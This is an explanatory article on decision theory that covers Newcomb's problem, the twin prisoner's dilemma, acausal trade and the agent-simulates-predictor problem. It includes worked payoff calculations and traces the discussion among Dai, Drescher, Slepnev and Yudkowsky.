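# The agent-simulates-predictor problem and acausal trade between agents of unequal power

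## Prediction, acausal trade and the kinds of unequal power

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it predicts the other's choice or because the two choices are correlated. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. In its simplest form, it concerns partners who can predict each other about equally well. The agent-simulates-predictor problem arises when their predictive abilities are unequal. If one partner can work out exactly what the other will do, it can treat that choice as settled, and keeping everything for itself then looks better whatever that choice is. A partner who expects this has no reason to give anything up. The problem is named after a variant of Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about prediction. In the variant, the person choosing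 can compute what the predictor will do.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. A participant faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The participant may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor studied the participant and put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The participant's choice cannot change what the box holds.

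| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column the lower row pays $1,000 more, which is the whole argument for two-boxing. The argument for one-boxing treats the choice as evidence about which column the participant is in. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the two expected payoffs:

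One-boxing: R × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher figure when 2,000,000 × R exceeds 1,001,000, or R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At 90% accuracy, the comparison is $900,000 against $101,000. With other prizes, the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, R would have to exceed 0.55. Nozick presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks two-boxing is correct in any version of the problem that could be staged today, but he doubts that people would behave as Nozick presumed.

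The derivation requires, as Neal states, that nothing the participant knows changes the probability that the prediction is right, given either choice. Neal uses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger to show how this condition can fail. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she is. Neal supposes that she also knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly favour taking both boxes. She can then deduce before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so one-boxing would get her nothing despite the predictor's record. An agent with enough computing time to run through its predictor's reasoning is in the same position, because it can calculate the prediction before choosing.

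### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. The table below uses the conventional payoffs, which Robert Axelrod used in a computer tournament of repeated games, as *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* recounts. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

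| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the 5 the temptation, the 3 the reward, the 1 the punishment and the 0 the sucker payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same terms. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it earns more whatever the other player does. But two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

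*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way. David Lewis had shown in 1979 that this version has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation corresponding to the $1,000,000. The evidential calculation is also similar. If the other player's choice matches one's own with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average, and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is therefore better only when p is above 5/7, about 71%. This threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because the gain from defecting is large relative to the reward for mutual cooperation, whereas $1,000 is tiny relative to $1,000,000.

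Two choices can match even if neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of that agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculators work, both will show 7336 when given 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display can infer what the other shows, though no signal passes between them. This kind of dependence, which comes from similar or connected reasoning, is called logical correlation.

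### Trade between agents who never meet

The encyclopedia entry on acausal trade at LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives a toy example of two programs, T and S, running in separate universes. T's goal is to get as much running time as possible, and S's is to get as much memory as possible. T's universe is rich in memory and S's is rich in time. To add illustrative numbers, suppose each program's surplus is worth 1 to it if it keeps the surplus for its own use, and 3 to the other program if it uses the surplus for the other's goal. If both keep their surplus, each gets 1. If both give, each gets 3. If one gives and the other keeps, the giver gets 0 and the keeper gets 4, so the payoffs have the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma.

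T and S exchange no messages, have no reputations to protect and have no court to enforce a deal. T could still decide to give if it believes that S will match whatever T does. T might believe this because it knows how S reasons and knows that S can predict T. T is then choosing between a payoff of 3 for giving and 1 for keeping. T might be tempted to cheat at the last moment, after S has committed itself, but according to the LessWrong entry, a partner good enough at prediction would have foreseen this and would not have given.

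T need not be sure that S exists. If T puts the probability of a suitable partner at q, giving returns 3q on average and keeping returns 1, so giving is worthwhile when q is above one third. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies similar reasoning to agents in different universes with different goals, and describes their situation as a collective prisoner's dilemma. One commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, an introductory essay, objects that an agent with no information about its partner faces an enormous number of possible partners, many with opposite wishes, and could not work out which of them to please. This seems a serious objection to trade with strangers in the wider universe, but it has less force in Newcomb's problem or the twin dilemma, where the description of the case specifies the partner.

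### What four decision theories tell an agent to do

An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the action with the best causal effects, so it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that cooperating with such an agent at a distance would be foolish, since it will not cooperate in return.

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent picks the action that would be the best news, given everything else it knows. It takes one box and cooperates with its twin.

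Yudkowsky and Soares proposed *functional decision theory*, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent chooses the output that would turn out best, given that a twin or a predictor's model may be computing the same function. This agent too takes one box and cooperates with its twin.

Wei Dai introduced *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy it would have judged best before learning what it now knows. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make (LessWrong, *Updateless Decision Theory*).

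A card game in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how choosing a policy differs from choosing an action. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she holds a low card, she would like to show it, because p is then 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing the card keeps p at one half and costs her 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice therefore hides even a low card, although she knows that showing it would save her 25 cents.

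Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent separates the theories in the same way. The participant sees the million before choosing, and the predictor put the million there only if it expected the participant to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that causal and evidential agents both take the two boxes, since the evidential agent's choice no longer gives it any evidence about the contents. A functional agent takes only the box with the million. They trace this to its updatelessness, meaning that it doesn't condition on what it has observed, rather than to its unusual notion of causation.

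### Uncertainty about a fixed fact

An agent can learn by computing as well as by looking. For example, nobody has computed the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi, although the definition of pi fixes it. Someone betting that the digit is a 7 should put the chance at about 10%. If they somehow proved that the digit was odd, the chance would rise to 20%, because, as *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) observes, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 would then seem equally likely. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows, but that one has not yet worked out, is called logical uncertainty. A long enough computation would resolve the uncertainty about the digit, but not uncertainty about a coin that has landed out of sight.

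Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty about mathematics, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. Suppose a certain digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic anything implies a true statement. The laws of probability make a conclusion at least as likely as whatever implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The paper's remedy is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. Dai's original statement of updateless theory had left open how to find these probabilities, assuming only that the agent had some "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply them.

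In acausal trade, a partner's choice can be like the digit. If S is a program and T knows its code and input, then S's choice follows from what T knows. Until T does the computation, T may be quite uncertain about S's choice, and T's own choice may be evidence about it. Once T has done the computation, it is as certain of S's choice as it is of a digit it has calculated.

### More computing time, stronger axioms, more resources

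"More powerful" can mean several things here, and writers on the subject often run them together.

An agent may have more *computing time*. It can then run its partner's program to the end, or search through more possible arguments about it, before it has to choose. This is the kind of power that creates the agent-simulates-predictor problem, because it turns the partner's choice from an open question into a known fact. It does so only if the agent can finish that particular calculation in time. An agent that is much faster than its partner but still can't finish remains logically uncertain about the partner's choice.

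An agent may instead have stronger *axioms*, the assumptions from which its proofs start. Extra computing time does not make up for weak axioms. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency no matter how long the search runs, whereas ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares the two kinds of power in two formal models. The agent with more computing time and weaker axioms than its predictor takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The agent with stronger axioms and less computing time takes one box and gets the million. In these models, stronger axioms do not harm the agent, and they help it work out how its choice and the prediction are related.

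Finally, an agent may have more *resources* to give or withhold, which affects the terms of a deal. In the example of T and S, if S has only a tenth of its former surplus, worth 0.1 to S and 0.3 to T, then T would lose by giving its whole surplus in exchange. But T could give a fraction f of its surplus, worth f to T and 3f to S. T gains if f is below 0.3, and S gains if 3f is above 0.1, so both gain at any fraction between about 3% and 30%. Having fewer resources therefore gets S worse terms but doesn't by itself rule out trade. According to the LessWrong entry, the weaker side must still be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger, so no terms would work if S had nothing that T wanted.

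All of this bargaining assumes that each side's giving depends on what the other will do, and a second commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* questions that assumption. The essay describes someone who leaves an apple where a vanished civilization would have wanted one, hoping that its descendants will give to charity in return. The commenter points out that if the descendants can check for the apple, the arrangement is ordinary cause and effect. If they can't, and they donate because they expect an apple, they will donate whether or not it is there, unless their expectation somehow depends on what the person actually does. Unequal computing time makes that dependence less certain. The party with less of it cannot run the other's program, though it may know or guess something of the other's policy, including what the other does after computing a partner's choice. This raises the question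 of whether the weaker party's choice still depends on the stronger party's policy once the stronger party can compute that choice.

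## A prisoner's dilemma in which one player can compute the other's move

In 2009, Wei Dai asked what happens to the logical correlation between two agents that use timeless decision theory when one has much more computing time than the other. Dai raised the question in an online discussion of the theory, an early form of functional decision theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky had just outlined.

Dai's players reason in similar ways but are not exact copies of each other. They play a single prisoner's dilemma in which the weaker player, which has less computing time, moves first, and the stronger player sees that move before making its own. Dai gave no payoffs for this game, but the earlier ones work here: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects.

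First suppose that the stronger player can't simulate the weaker one. If it updates on what it sees, it will defect, because once it knows the other's move, its own choice is no longer evidence about that move. An updateless player does better, because a policy of answering cooperation with cooperation makes a similar player more likely to open with cooperation. It therefore cooperates even when it has seen the other cooperate and could get 5 by defecting.

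Dai then gave the stronger player enough computing power to simulate the weaker one perfectly, and the good outcome fell apart:

1. The stronger player runs the weaker player's program to the end and learns its move.
2. No uncertainty about that move remains, so the stronger player's own choice can no longer be evidence about it. The correlation is gone.
3. With the weaker player's move settled, defecting pays more whichever move it was. The stronger player defects.
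4. The weaker player expects this. Cooperating would get it nothing, so it defects too.

Each player ends up with 1, when each could have had 3.

### Seeing a move and calculating it

It is odd that the simulation does any harm, since the stronger player was going to see the move anyway. What matters is the route by which the information arrives. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes an agent that knows its own program, S, and has an input, X, containing all its memories and observations. For each output Y that it might give, the agent estimates how the things it cares about would turn out if S returned Y on input X. It then chooses the Y with the highest value of

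Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is how much the agent values that history, and P_Y(E) is the probability of the history on the supposition that the output is Y. The agent never strikes out a history just because X shows that it didn't happen.

Dai's own illustration is counterfactual mugging. A coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to hand over $100. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have received $10,000, provided a predictor expected it to pay on heads. If paying raises the probability of a favourable prediction by d, it costs $100 in the heads history and gains an expected $10,000 × d in the tails history. The two histories are equally likely, so paying is worthwhile when d is above 1%. Seeing heads doesn't change this calculation, because the agent still counts the tails history. But if the agent could work out the prediction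 before choosing, d would be zero and the agent would keep its $100.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Under Dai's formula, the stronger player doesn't update on what it observes, but it can still update on what it calculates. If it sees the other player's move, that move is part of X, which it treats as one of several inputs it might have received. If it calculates the move instead, the result changes the probabilities themselves. Every P_Y then assigns certainty to the same move, so no choice of Y looks better for having encouraged cooperation.

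The probabilities come from the "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai assumed without specifying. He recognised that the outcome of his example depends on how this routine works. If it is designed to be as accurate as possible, it will simulate the weaker player whenever it can. A less thorough routine might earn the stronger player more, but the agent optimises only its output and takes the routine as given, so it cannot choose the less thorough one. In 2009 Dai had no remedy and considered the case unsolved. Logical inductors, invented later, are a candidate for the routine, but they do not remove the difficulty because their probabilities also improve as they compute. Policy selection is a later attempt to let the agent choose how it uses such calculations.

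### Can the first move depend on the second?

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, doubted that the simulation would produce a definite move. He argued that if the weaker player's move depends on the stronger player's, the stronger player would find only a function of its own choice, such as "cooperate if the other cooperates". Dai replied that a player with more computing power can keep simulating the other player until that player runs out of time and has to output something.

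Dai seems to be right about this. Suppose the weaker player can compute for 1,000 steps and the stronger player for a million. The weaker player may spend its steps on a partial simulation, a proof or a guess, but after 1,000 steps it has made a move, and the stronger player can repeat every step. If the stronger player's output takes longer than that to find, the weaker player can respond only to what it has concluded about the stronger player in that time, not to the output itself. Nesov's point still partly holds, because that conclusion may concern the stronger player's policy, and a different policy might have led the weaker player to a different conclusion and a different move.

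Nesov also thought exact simulation was a poor method. General facts about a program can often be proved without running it, and he asked why the stronger player would choose to provoke mutual defection. Avoiding brute force doesn't help much by itself, because a proof that the weaker player cooperates removes the uncertainty just as thoroughly as a simulation. A proof that it cooperates *if* the stronger player reciprocates would be more useful, but the stronger player would have to look for that proof while avoiding the unconditional one. Dai answered that in his formulation the stronger player doesn't choose whether to simulate, because the subroutine decides. He added that simulating is sometimes clearly right. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, knowing the other's move wins the game, so a general ban on simulating would forfeit those wins.

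Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that a rational agent shouldn't regret having more computing power, because it can always use less. Dai saw two problems with holding back. Similar opponents might also hold back, and an opponent too weak to simulate the agent might not trust it. The second problem seems more serious here, because a stronger player that refrains from simulating, or simulates and then cooperates anyway, gains nothing from its restraint unless the weaker player expects it.

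A participant who joined the discussion late asked how the weaker player, which can't simulate the stronger one, could know that the stronger one will defect. The same participant suggested that the weaker player could reason in general terms that anyone able to simulate it will decide that the two choices are uncorrelated, and will defect. This reasoning takes very little computation, but it treats strong players as a class, so a weaker player relying on it would defect even against a strong player that would reciprocate cooperation.

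### The piece of cardboard and the "stupid winner"

In the same discussion, Dai described what he called the "stupid winner" problem, in which the less sophisticated player does better than everyone else. In one example, a host named Omega has built two agents that follow timeless decision theory, and a contestant designs a third. Omega shows the contestant's program to its own two agents, then picks two of the three agents at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Neither player knows which of the other two agents it is facing. If both cooperate, each gets 5; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0.

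If the contestant submits a causal agent, that agent will defect. Each of Omega's timeless agents is then equally likely to face the causal agent or the other timeless agent, which will make the same choice as it does. Cooperating earns 2.5 on average and defecting earns 1, so Omega's agents cooperate, and the causal agent gets 6 when it plays. A third timeless agent would get only 5. Even a contestant who believes in timeless decision theory therefore has a reason to submit an agent that doesn't use it.

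Yudkowsky compared this to a prisoner's dilemma with some chance of playing against a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. Timeless agents may keep cooperating if that chance is low enough. With Dai's payoffs, it must be under 80%, because cooperating earns 5 whenever the opponent is not cardboard and defecting earns 1 regardless. Yudkowsky didn't accept that sometimes beating these agents made the cardboard smarter or more rational than they were, since it can't adapt to anything more complicated. He also asked who had written the "D". A contestant who chooses "D" because timeless agents will tolerate it has reasoned about how they will respond, and they can reason about the contestant in return. They might defect against any causal agent they are shown, so that nobody has an incentive to submit one.

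Dai granted that the game could go that way, but he saw at least two stable outcomes and no principle for choosing between them. Another participant pointed out that threats are useless if nobody designed the agent. For example, a random mutation might produce one causal agent in a large population of timeless ones, and if it looked like the others, it could expect to do very well.

Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* gives a larger version, with one causal agent and 99 agents that follow logical decision theory, the family that includes timeless and functional decision theory. If every pair plays once for the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each logical agent gets 3 from each of the 98 others like it and nothing from the causal agent, for a total of 294. The causal agent gets 5 from each of the 99 logical agents, for a total of 495. If everyone defected, each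 agent would get only 99, so the logical agents are right to cooperate given their situation, even though they score far less than the causal agent.

Arbital offers two defences of logical decision theory. In one, a logical agent has a slightly different algorithm, so its choice isn't correlated with those of the other 98. It would score as well as the causal agent in the tournament and better in Newcomb's problem. This suggests that the causal agent's advantage comes from being uncorrelated with the others and has little to do with causal reasoning. But as Yudkowsky noted in 2009, an agent already correlated with the others can't easily gain this advantage by deciding to make itself different, because the agents that think like it will decide the same.

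The other defence is that the tournament is unfair, because the same move has different consequences for the two agents. The logical agent faces 98 players who will mirror its choice, and the causal agent faces none. Arbital illustrates this with a $20 bill lying in the street. Two days ago, Omega bombed an orphanage if the logical algorithm was going to output "pick it up". A logical agent leaves the bill alone, while a causal agent takes it and thinks the logical agent is foolish. Arbital concedes, however, that the tournament looks like a fairly natural situation in which a causal agent would earn more.

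Dai still considered the problem unsolved fourteen years later, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023). He worries that a causal agent in such a population has no reason to become more like the others, which makes it harder to present updateless theory as a clear advance. He also lists the difficulty of making an agent updateless about logical facts. One commenter replies that the "stupid winner" is nothing special, because you always benefit when others believe their choices are correlated with yours and you know they aren't, just as you benefit from knowing you can cheat undetected.

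A second commenter sketches a theory in which agents start by demanding their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands until some group can guarantee what its members are asking for. Two players who lower their demands at a similar pace cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but if one does so much faster than the other, they may both defect. The commenter describes some of this as half-baked, and Dai was unconvinced, partly because the outcome depends on prior beliefs that the theory doesn't specify. If the theory is right, though, inequality between players can prevent cooperation even when neither simulates the other.

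The causal agent in Omega's game wins only because its opponents can't tell when they are facing it. If they recognised it with probability k and defected whenever they did, it would earn 6 − 5k on average. When k is above one fifth, this is less than the 5 available to a timeless agent, assuming timeless agents never mistake each other for causal ones.

### How well the weaker player reads the stronger

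Recognition matters in the two-player case as well. The following example is constructed for illustration and isn't Dai's. The stronger player has two possible policies. It can reciprocate, answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, or it can always defect. The weaker player can't run the stronger player's program, but it can examine it and form an opinion about the policy, which is correct with probability q in either case. It cooperates if it reads "reciprocates" and defects if it reads "defects". The stronger player's payoffs are then:

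| Stronger player's policy | Weaker player reads it correctly | Weaker player misreads it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocate | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2q |
| Always defect | 1 | 5 | 5 − 4q |

The stronger player does better on average by reciprocating only if 1 + 2q is greater than 5 − 4q, which means that q, the weaker player's accuracy, must exceed 2/3. At 90% accuracy, the stronger player averages 2.8 by reciprocating and 1.4 by defecting. If the weaker player is only guessing, the averages are 2 and 3, so the stronger player should defect.

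Cooperating with a defector is the worse of the two mistakes, because it weakens the stronger player's incentive to reciprocate twice as much as defecting against a reciprocator does. Let a be the probability that the weaker player cooperates with a reciprocator, and b the probability that it cooperates with a defector. The stronger player earns 1 + 2a by reciprocating and 1 + 4b by defecting, so it does better by reciprocating when a is more than twice b. A suspicious weaker player that cooperates with 60% of reciprocators and 10% of defectors easily meets this condition. A trusting one that cooperates with 95% of reciprocators and 50% of defectors just misses it, so the stronger player does slightly better by defecting.

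Dai's original argument corresponds to a and b both being 0. The weaker player expects every strong player to defect, so it defects too, and a strong player gets 1 whether or not it reciprocates. If a and b are both 1, the weaker player always cooperates, and the stronger player gets 5 by defecting but only 3 by cooperating. In both cases the weaker player's move doesn't depend on the stronger player's policy, so the stronger player gains nothing by adopting the cooperative one.

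The weaker player also needs a reason to act on its reading. Cooperating gets it 3 from a reciprocator and 0 from a defector, while defecting gets it 1 from either, so it should cooperate if it thinks the chance of facing a reciprocator is above one third. With q at 90%, it does best to follow its reading if it initially thought that between about 5% and 82% of strong players reciprocate. If reciprocation is common enough to push that initial estimate above the range, it would cooperate even after an unfavourable reading, and strong players could then defect without losing its cooperation.

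In acausal trade the stronger player never sees the other's move and has to predict it, so its own accuracy, s, matters too. If the weaker player knows that it is dealing with a reciprocator, its calculation is the same as in the dilemma between twins, and it should cooperate only if s exceeds 5/7. More computing time helps the stronger player predict the weaker one's move, and that ability gives the weaker player a reason to cooperate. But the extra time may also let the stronger player run a program too complicated for its partner to assess. That could weaken the stronger player's reason to reciprocate, which comes from the weaker player's ability to read its policy.

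Even a crude prediction by the weaker player can be good enough. In a related game about dividing ten dollars, a commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that the supposedly weaker human also predicts the stronger player's response correctly. The human knows that the other player is an excellent predictor and works out how such a player would respond, without simulating anything.

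## Newcomb's problem with a predictor weaker than the agent

In April 2010, Gary Drescher turned Dai's dilemma into a version of Newcomb's problem, called the agent-simulates-predictor problem, by replacing the weaker player with a predictor. A small mailing list on decision theory was already discussing such puzzles, and one of its members, Vladimir Slepnev, presented Drescher's to a wider audience in May 2011 in *Example decision theory problem* (Slepnev, 2011). Drescher commented there that Dai and others had found the difficulty before him in prisoner's dilemmas, from which he had distilled it.

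The Newcomb version is simpler than the prisoner's dilemma because the predictor has nothing at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, the weaker player has its own payoffs and must decide whether cooperating is worth the risk. Without that decision, the only thing left to examine is how unequal computing time affects the link between the prediction and the choice.

### From simulation to an empty box

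The payoffs are the same as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The agent follows updateless decision theory and has enough computing time to run the predictor's whole program. The predictor has far less time and can't run the agent's whole program, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute.

The predictor has to act before the agent does, so it reasons about what the agent will do later:

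1. When its turn comes, the agent will run the predictor's program and learn the prediction.
2. The agent will then give that prediction a probability of 1, whether it imagines taking one box or both. It will no longer regard the prediction as depending on its own choice.
3. If the prediction was one-boxing, the agent will compare $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one. If the prediction was two-boxing, it will compare $1,000 with nothing. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead in both cases, so the agent will take both boxes.
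4. The predictor therefore predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The agent runs the predictor's program, learns that the opaque box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A weak predictor can forecast a much stronger agent because the argument in step 3 covers both possible predictions. The predictor can therefore tell where the agent's simulation will lead without running that simulation or knowing its own answer in advance. In Slepnev's formal version, the predictor searches for shorter proofs than the agent does but has stronger axioms, which let it trust this argument.

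If the same agent had too little time to finish the simulation, it would take one box and get the million. The extra computing time costs it $999,000. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* introduces the problem as one where more computing power appears to hurt the agent. A program that always takes one box, without calculating anything, would also get the million.

The problem also arises outside updateless theory. A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* makes a similar argument about AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI can easily work out whether the box is full, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor can easily foresee that it will.

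### The predictor is right throughout

Another commenter thought that the problem contradicts itself. We work out what the predictor does by assuming that it foresees the agent's two-boxing, but we work out what the agent does by assuming that the predictor would behave the same way whatever the agent chose. The predictor therefore seems to predict correctly in one half of the argument and not in the other.

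But the two assumptions are consistent. The first is that the predictor expects two-boxing and the agent does in fact two-box. The second describes how the agent evaluates its options. When it considers taking only the opaque box, it holds the prediction fixed, so in that imagined case the predictor would be wrong. The agent never acts out that case, so no prediction fails. One can still criticise the agent for imagining its options this way.

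Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar criticism of causal decision theory. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death perfectly predicts where a traveller will be tomorrow and goes there to collect her. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. A causal agent believes that Death will be wherever it goes, but it weighs its options by imagining that it moves while Death stays put, so it may pay for a pointless journey. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, the agent's hypotheticals do not match its beliefs. The updateless agent in Drescher's problem has the same mismatch for a different reason. It has calculated the prediction, and the probabilities it uses rule out any other, though it has no general rule of holding predictions fixed.

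The commenter, who admitted to some confusion, also argued that if the predictor's answer is already determined when the agent runs the simulation, then so is the agent's decision. On this view, the agent must have made its real choice earlier, and asking what it should have chosen then is just the ordinary Newcomb's problem. This seems right as advice to someone designing an agent, but the agent as described doesn't choose anything until it has finished calculating, so it has no earlier decision to get right.

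A participant in a 2010 discussion of updateless theory dismissed the problem, arguing that the predictor's output doesn't depend on the agent's decision, so the predictor might as well be a rock. On this view, the agent loses only because whoever wrote the problem chose a rock marked "two-boxing". Drescher agreed that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision in the sense of "depend" that updateless theory used at the time. But the dispute was over whether that is the right sense to use when choosing, so appealing to the theory couldn't settle it.

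Dai gave a more direct answer thirteen years later. The predictor reasons about the agent and expects it to two-box because the agent will update on whatever it calculates. The same predictor could reach the opposite conclusion about a different kind of agent, whereas a rock's "prediction" would be the same for any agent. The prediction therefore depends on the agent's policy, even though the agent, having computed the prediction, can no longer find that dependence when it compares its two actions.

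### Why the agent doesn't treat the box as transparent

An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where it can see the million. One commenter argued that simulating the predictor is no different from looking into a transparent box, so the agent should one-box here too. The commenter drew the problem as a game in which the agent learns the prediction and then acts. This gives it four possible policies:

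| Policy | What the predictor expects | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the prediction | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever the prediction | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor expected | Either would be correct | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Neither would be correct | $1,001,000 or $0 |

Always taking one box is the best policy unless the predictor would predict one-boxing more than about 99.9% of the time when facing an agent that does the opposite of the prediction. That agent would then earn more than $1,000,000 on average.

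The table also shows that the original statement doesn't say what the predictor does when no prediction, or more than one, would be correct. Slepnev suggested borrowing a rule from Drescher's own transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if it saw the million. If an agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box, but finds the box empty and takes both, the predictor has still made a mistake. With this rule, an agent can't create a paradox by doing the opposite of whatever prediction the box reveals.

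Slepnev was still not satisfied with the diagram, because he thought that logical uncertainty had to be addressed directly and that a diagram leaves it unspecified. The commenter conceded that a diagram can show the best policy only if there is a theory of how to draw it. This diagram treats the result of the simulation as an observation, whereas in Dai's theory a calculated result changes the probabilities themselves. Under Dai's theory, the agent therefore can't compare the policies in the table with one another, because half of the table already has a probability of zero when it compares its options.

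### Having a long calculation and using it

A commenter on Slepnev's post asked about an agent that proves it will get only $1,000 if it relies on any proof longer than a certain length. Could the agent then use only shorter proofs and take one box?

The reply was that the agent could prove this, but existing versions of the theory gave it no way to respond. Finding the long proof would also do no harm unless the agent used it. An agent could calculate the prediction, ignore the result and take one box anyway. A predictor that understood this about the agent would fill the box, and the agent would receive $1,000,000 while knowing for certain that it could have taken another $1,000. Slepnev said that he would like a decision theory that did this automatically when needed, but that the one in his formalisation did not. He had described the same difficulty in 2010, when he remarked that the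 existing formal versions of updateless theory had no concept of "stop thinking".

Drescher later devised two variants that separate the ability to stop simulating early from the ability to ignore the result. In the first, the agent must output a complete simulation of the predictor before it says "one box" or "two boxes", or it gets nothing. In the second, the rules of the problem are encrypted and the simulation is the key, and the agent knows only that running the simulation will reveal the rules. An agent that avoids simulating the predictor would get nothing in the first variant and would never learn what problem it faced in the second.

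A proponent of stopping early replied that an agent might cope with the compulsory simulation by treating its output as several separate choices, settling on "one box" first and filling in the simulation afterwards. This would need a rule for dividing up the output, and the agent might have trouble proving in advance that it would simulate the predictor correctly. The proponent had no good answer to the encrypted version, in which the agent already has the harmful information by the time it knows that it is in a Newcomb problem.

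Drescher asked what principle would tell an agent to discard some conclusions it had already reached. Dai's rock-paper-scissors example showed that discarding every calculation about other agents would go too far. The agent needs to recognise when others' behaviour depends on whether it will use what it knows. In the encrypted version, it has to recognise this after learning the answer, without letting the answer influence its judgement of how to use it.

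### Is it a fair test?

Losing money in one problem doesn't always count against a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards agents for following the rule "choose the option that comes first in the alphabet" and punishes all others. Agents that follow the rule would do very well there, but that is no reason to adopt it. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor fills the box for any agent it expects to take one box, whatever the agent's reasons.

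This standard matters because Yudkowsky and Soares report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory loses to a rival, and Drescher's problem may cause trouble for this whole family of theories. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the standard is hard to make precise. Suppose, for example, that someone keeps a copy of a functional agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on actions, yet the functional agent always loses and other agents may win.

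Chris Leong argued on LessWrong that Drescher's problem fails the fairness test. Newcomb's problem is defended as fair because the predictor ignores how an agent reaches its decision. A predictor with limited computing power can't ignore this, because it can reliably predict only agents whose algorithms are simple enough for it to follow. If two agents make the same choice by different methods, it may predict only one of them correctly. Leong added that an unfair problem can still be worth studying, since life is often unfair.

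A simpler version of the problem makes this dependence explicit. The predictor runs the agent's program for N steps, and if the program hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes two-boxing. With N set at 1,000 for illustration, the payoffs are:

| Agent's choice | Decides after 50 steps | Decides after 900,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

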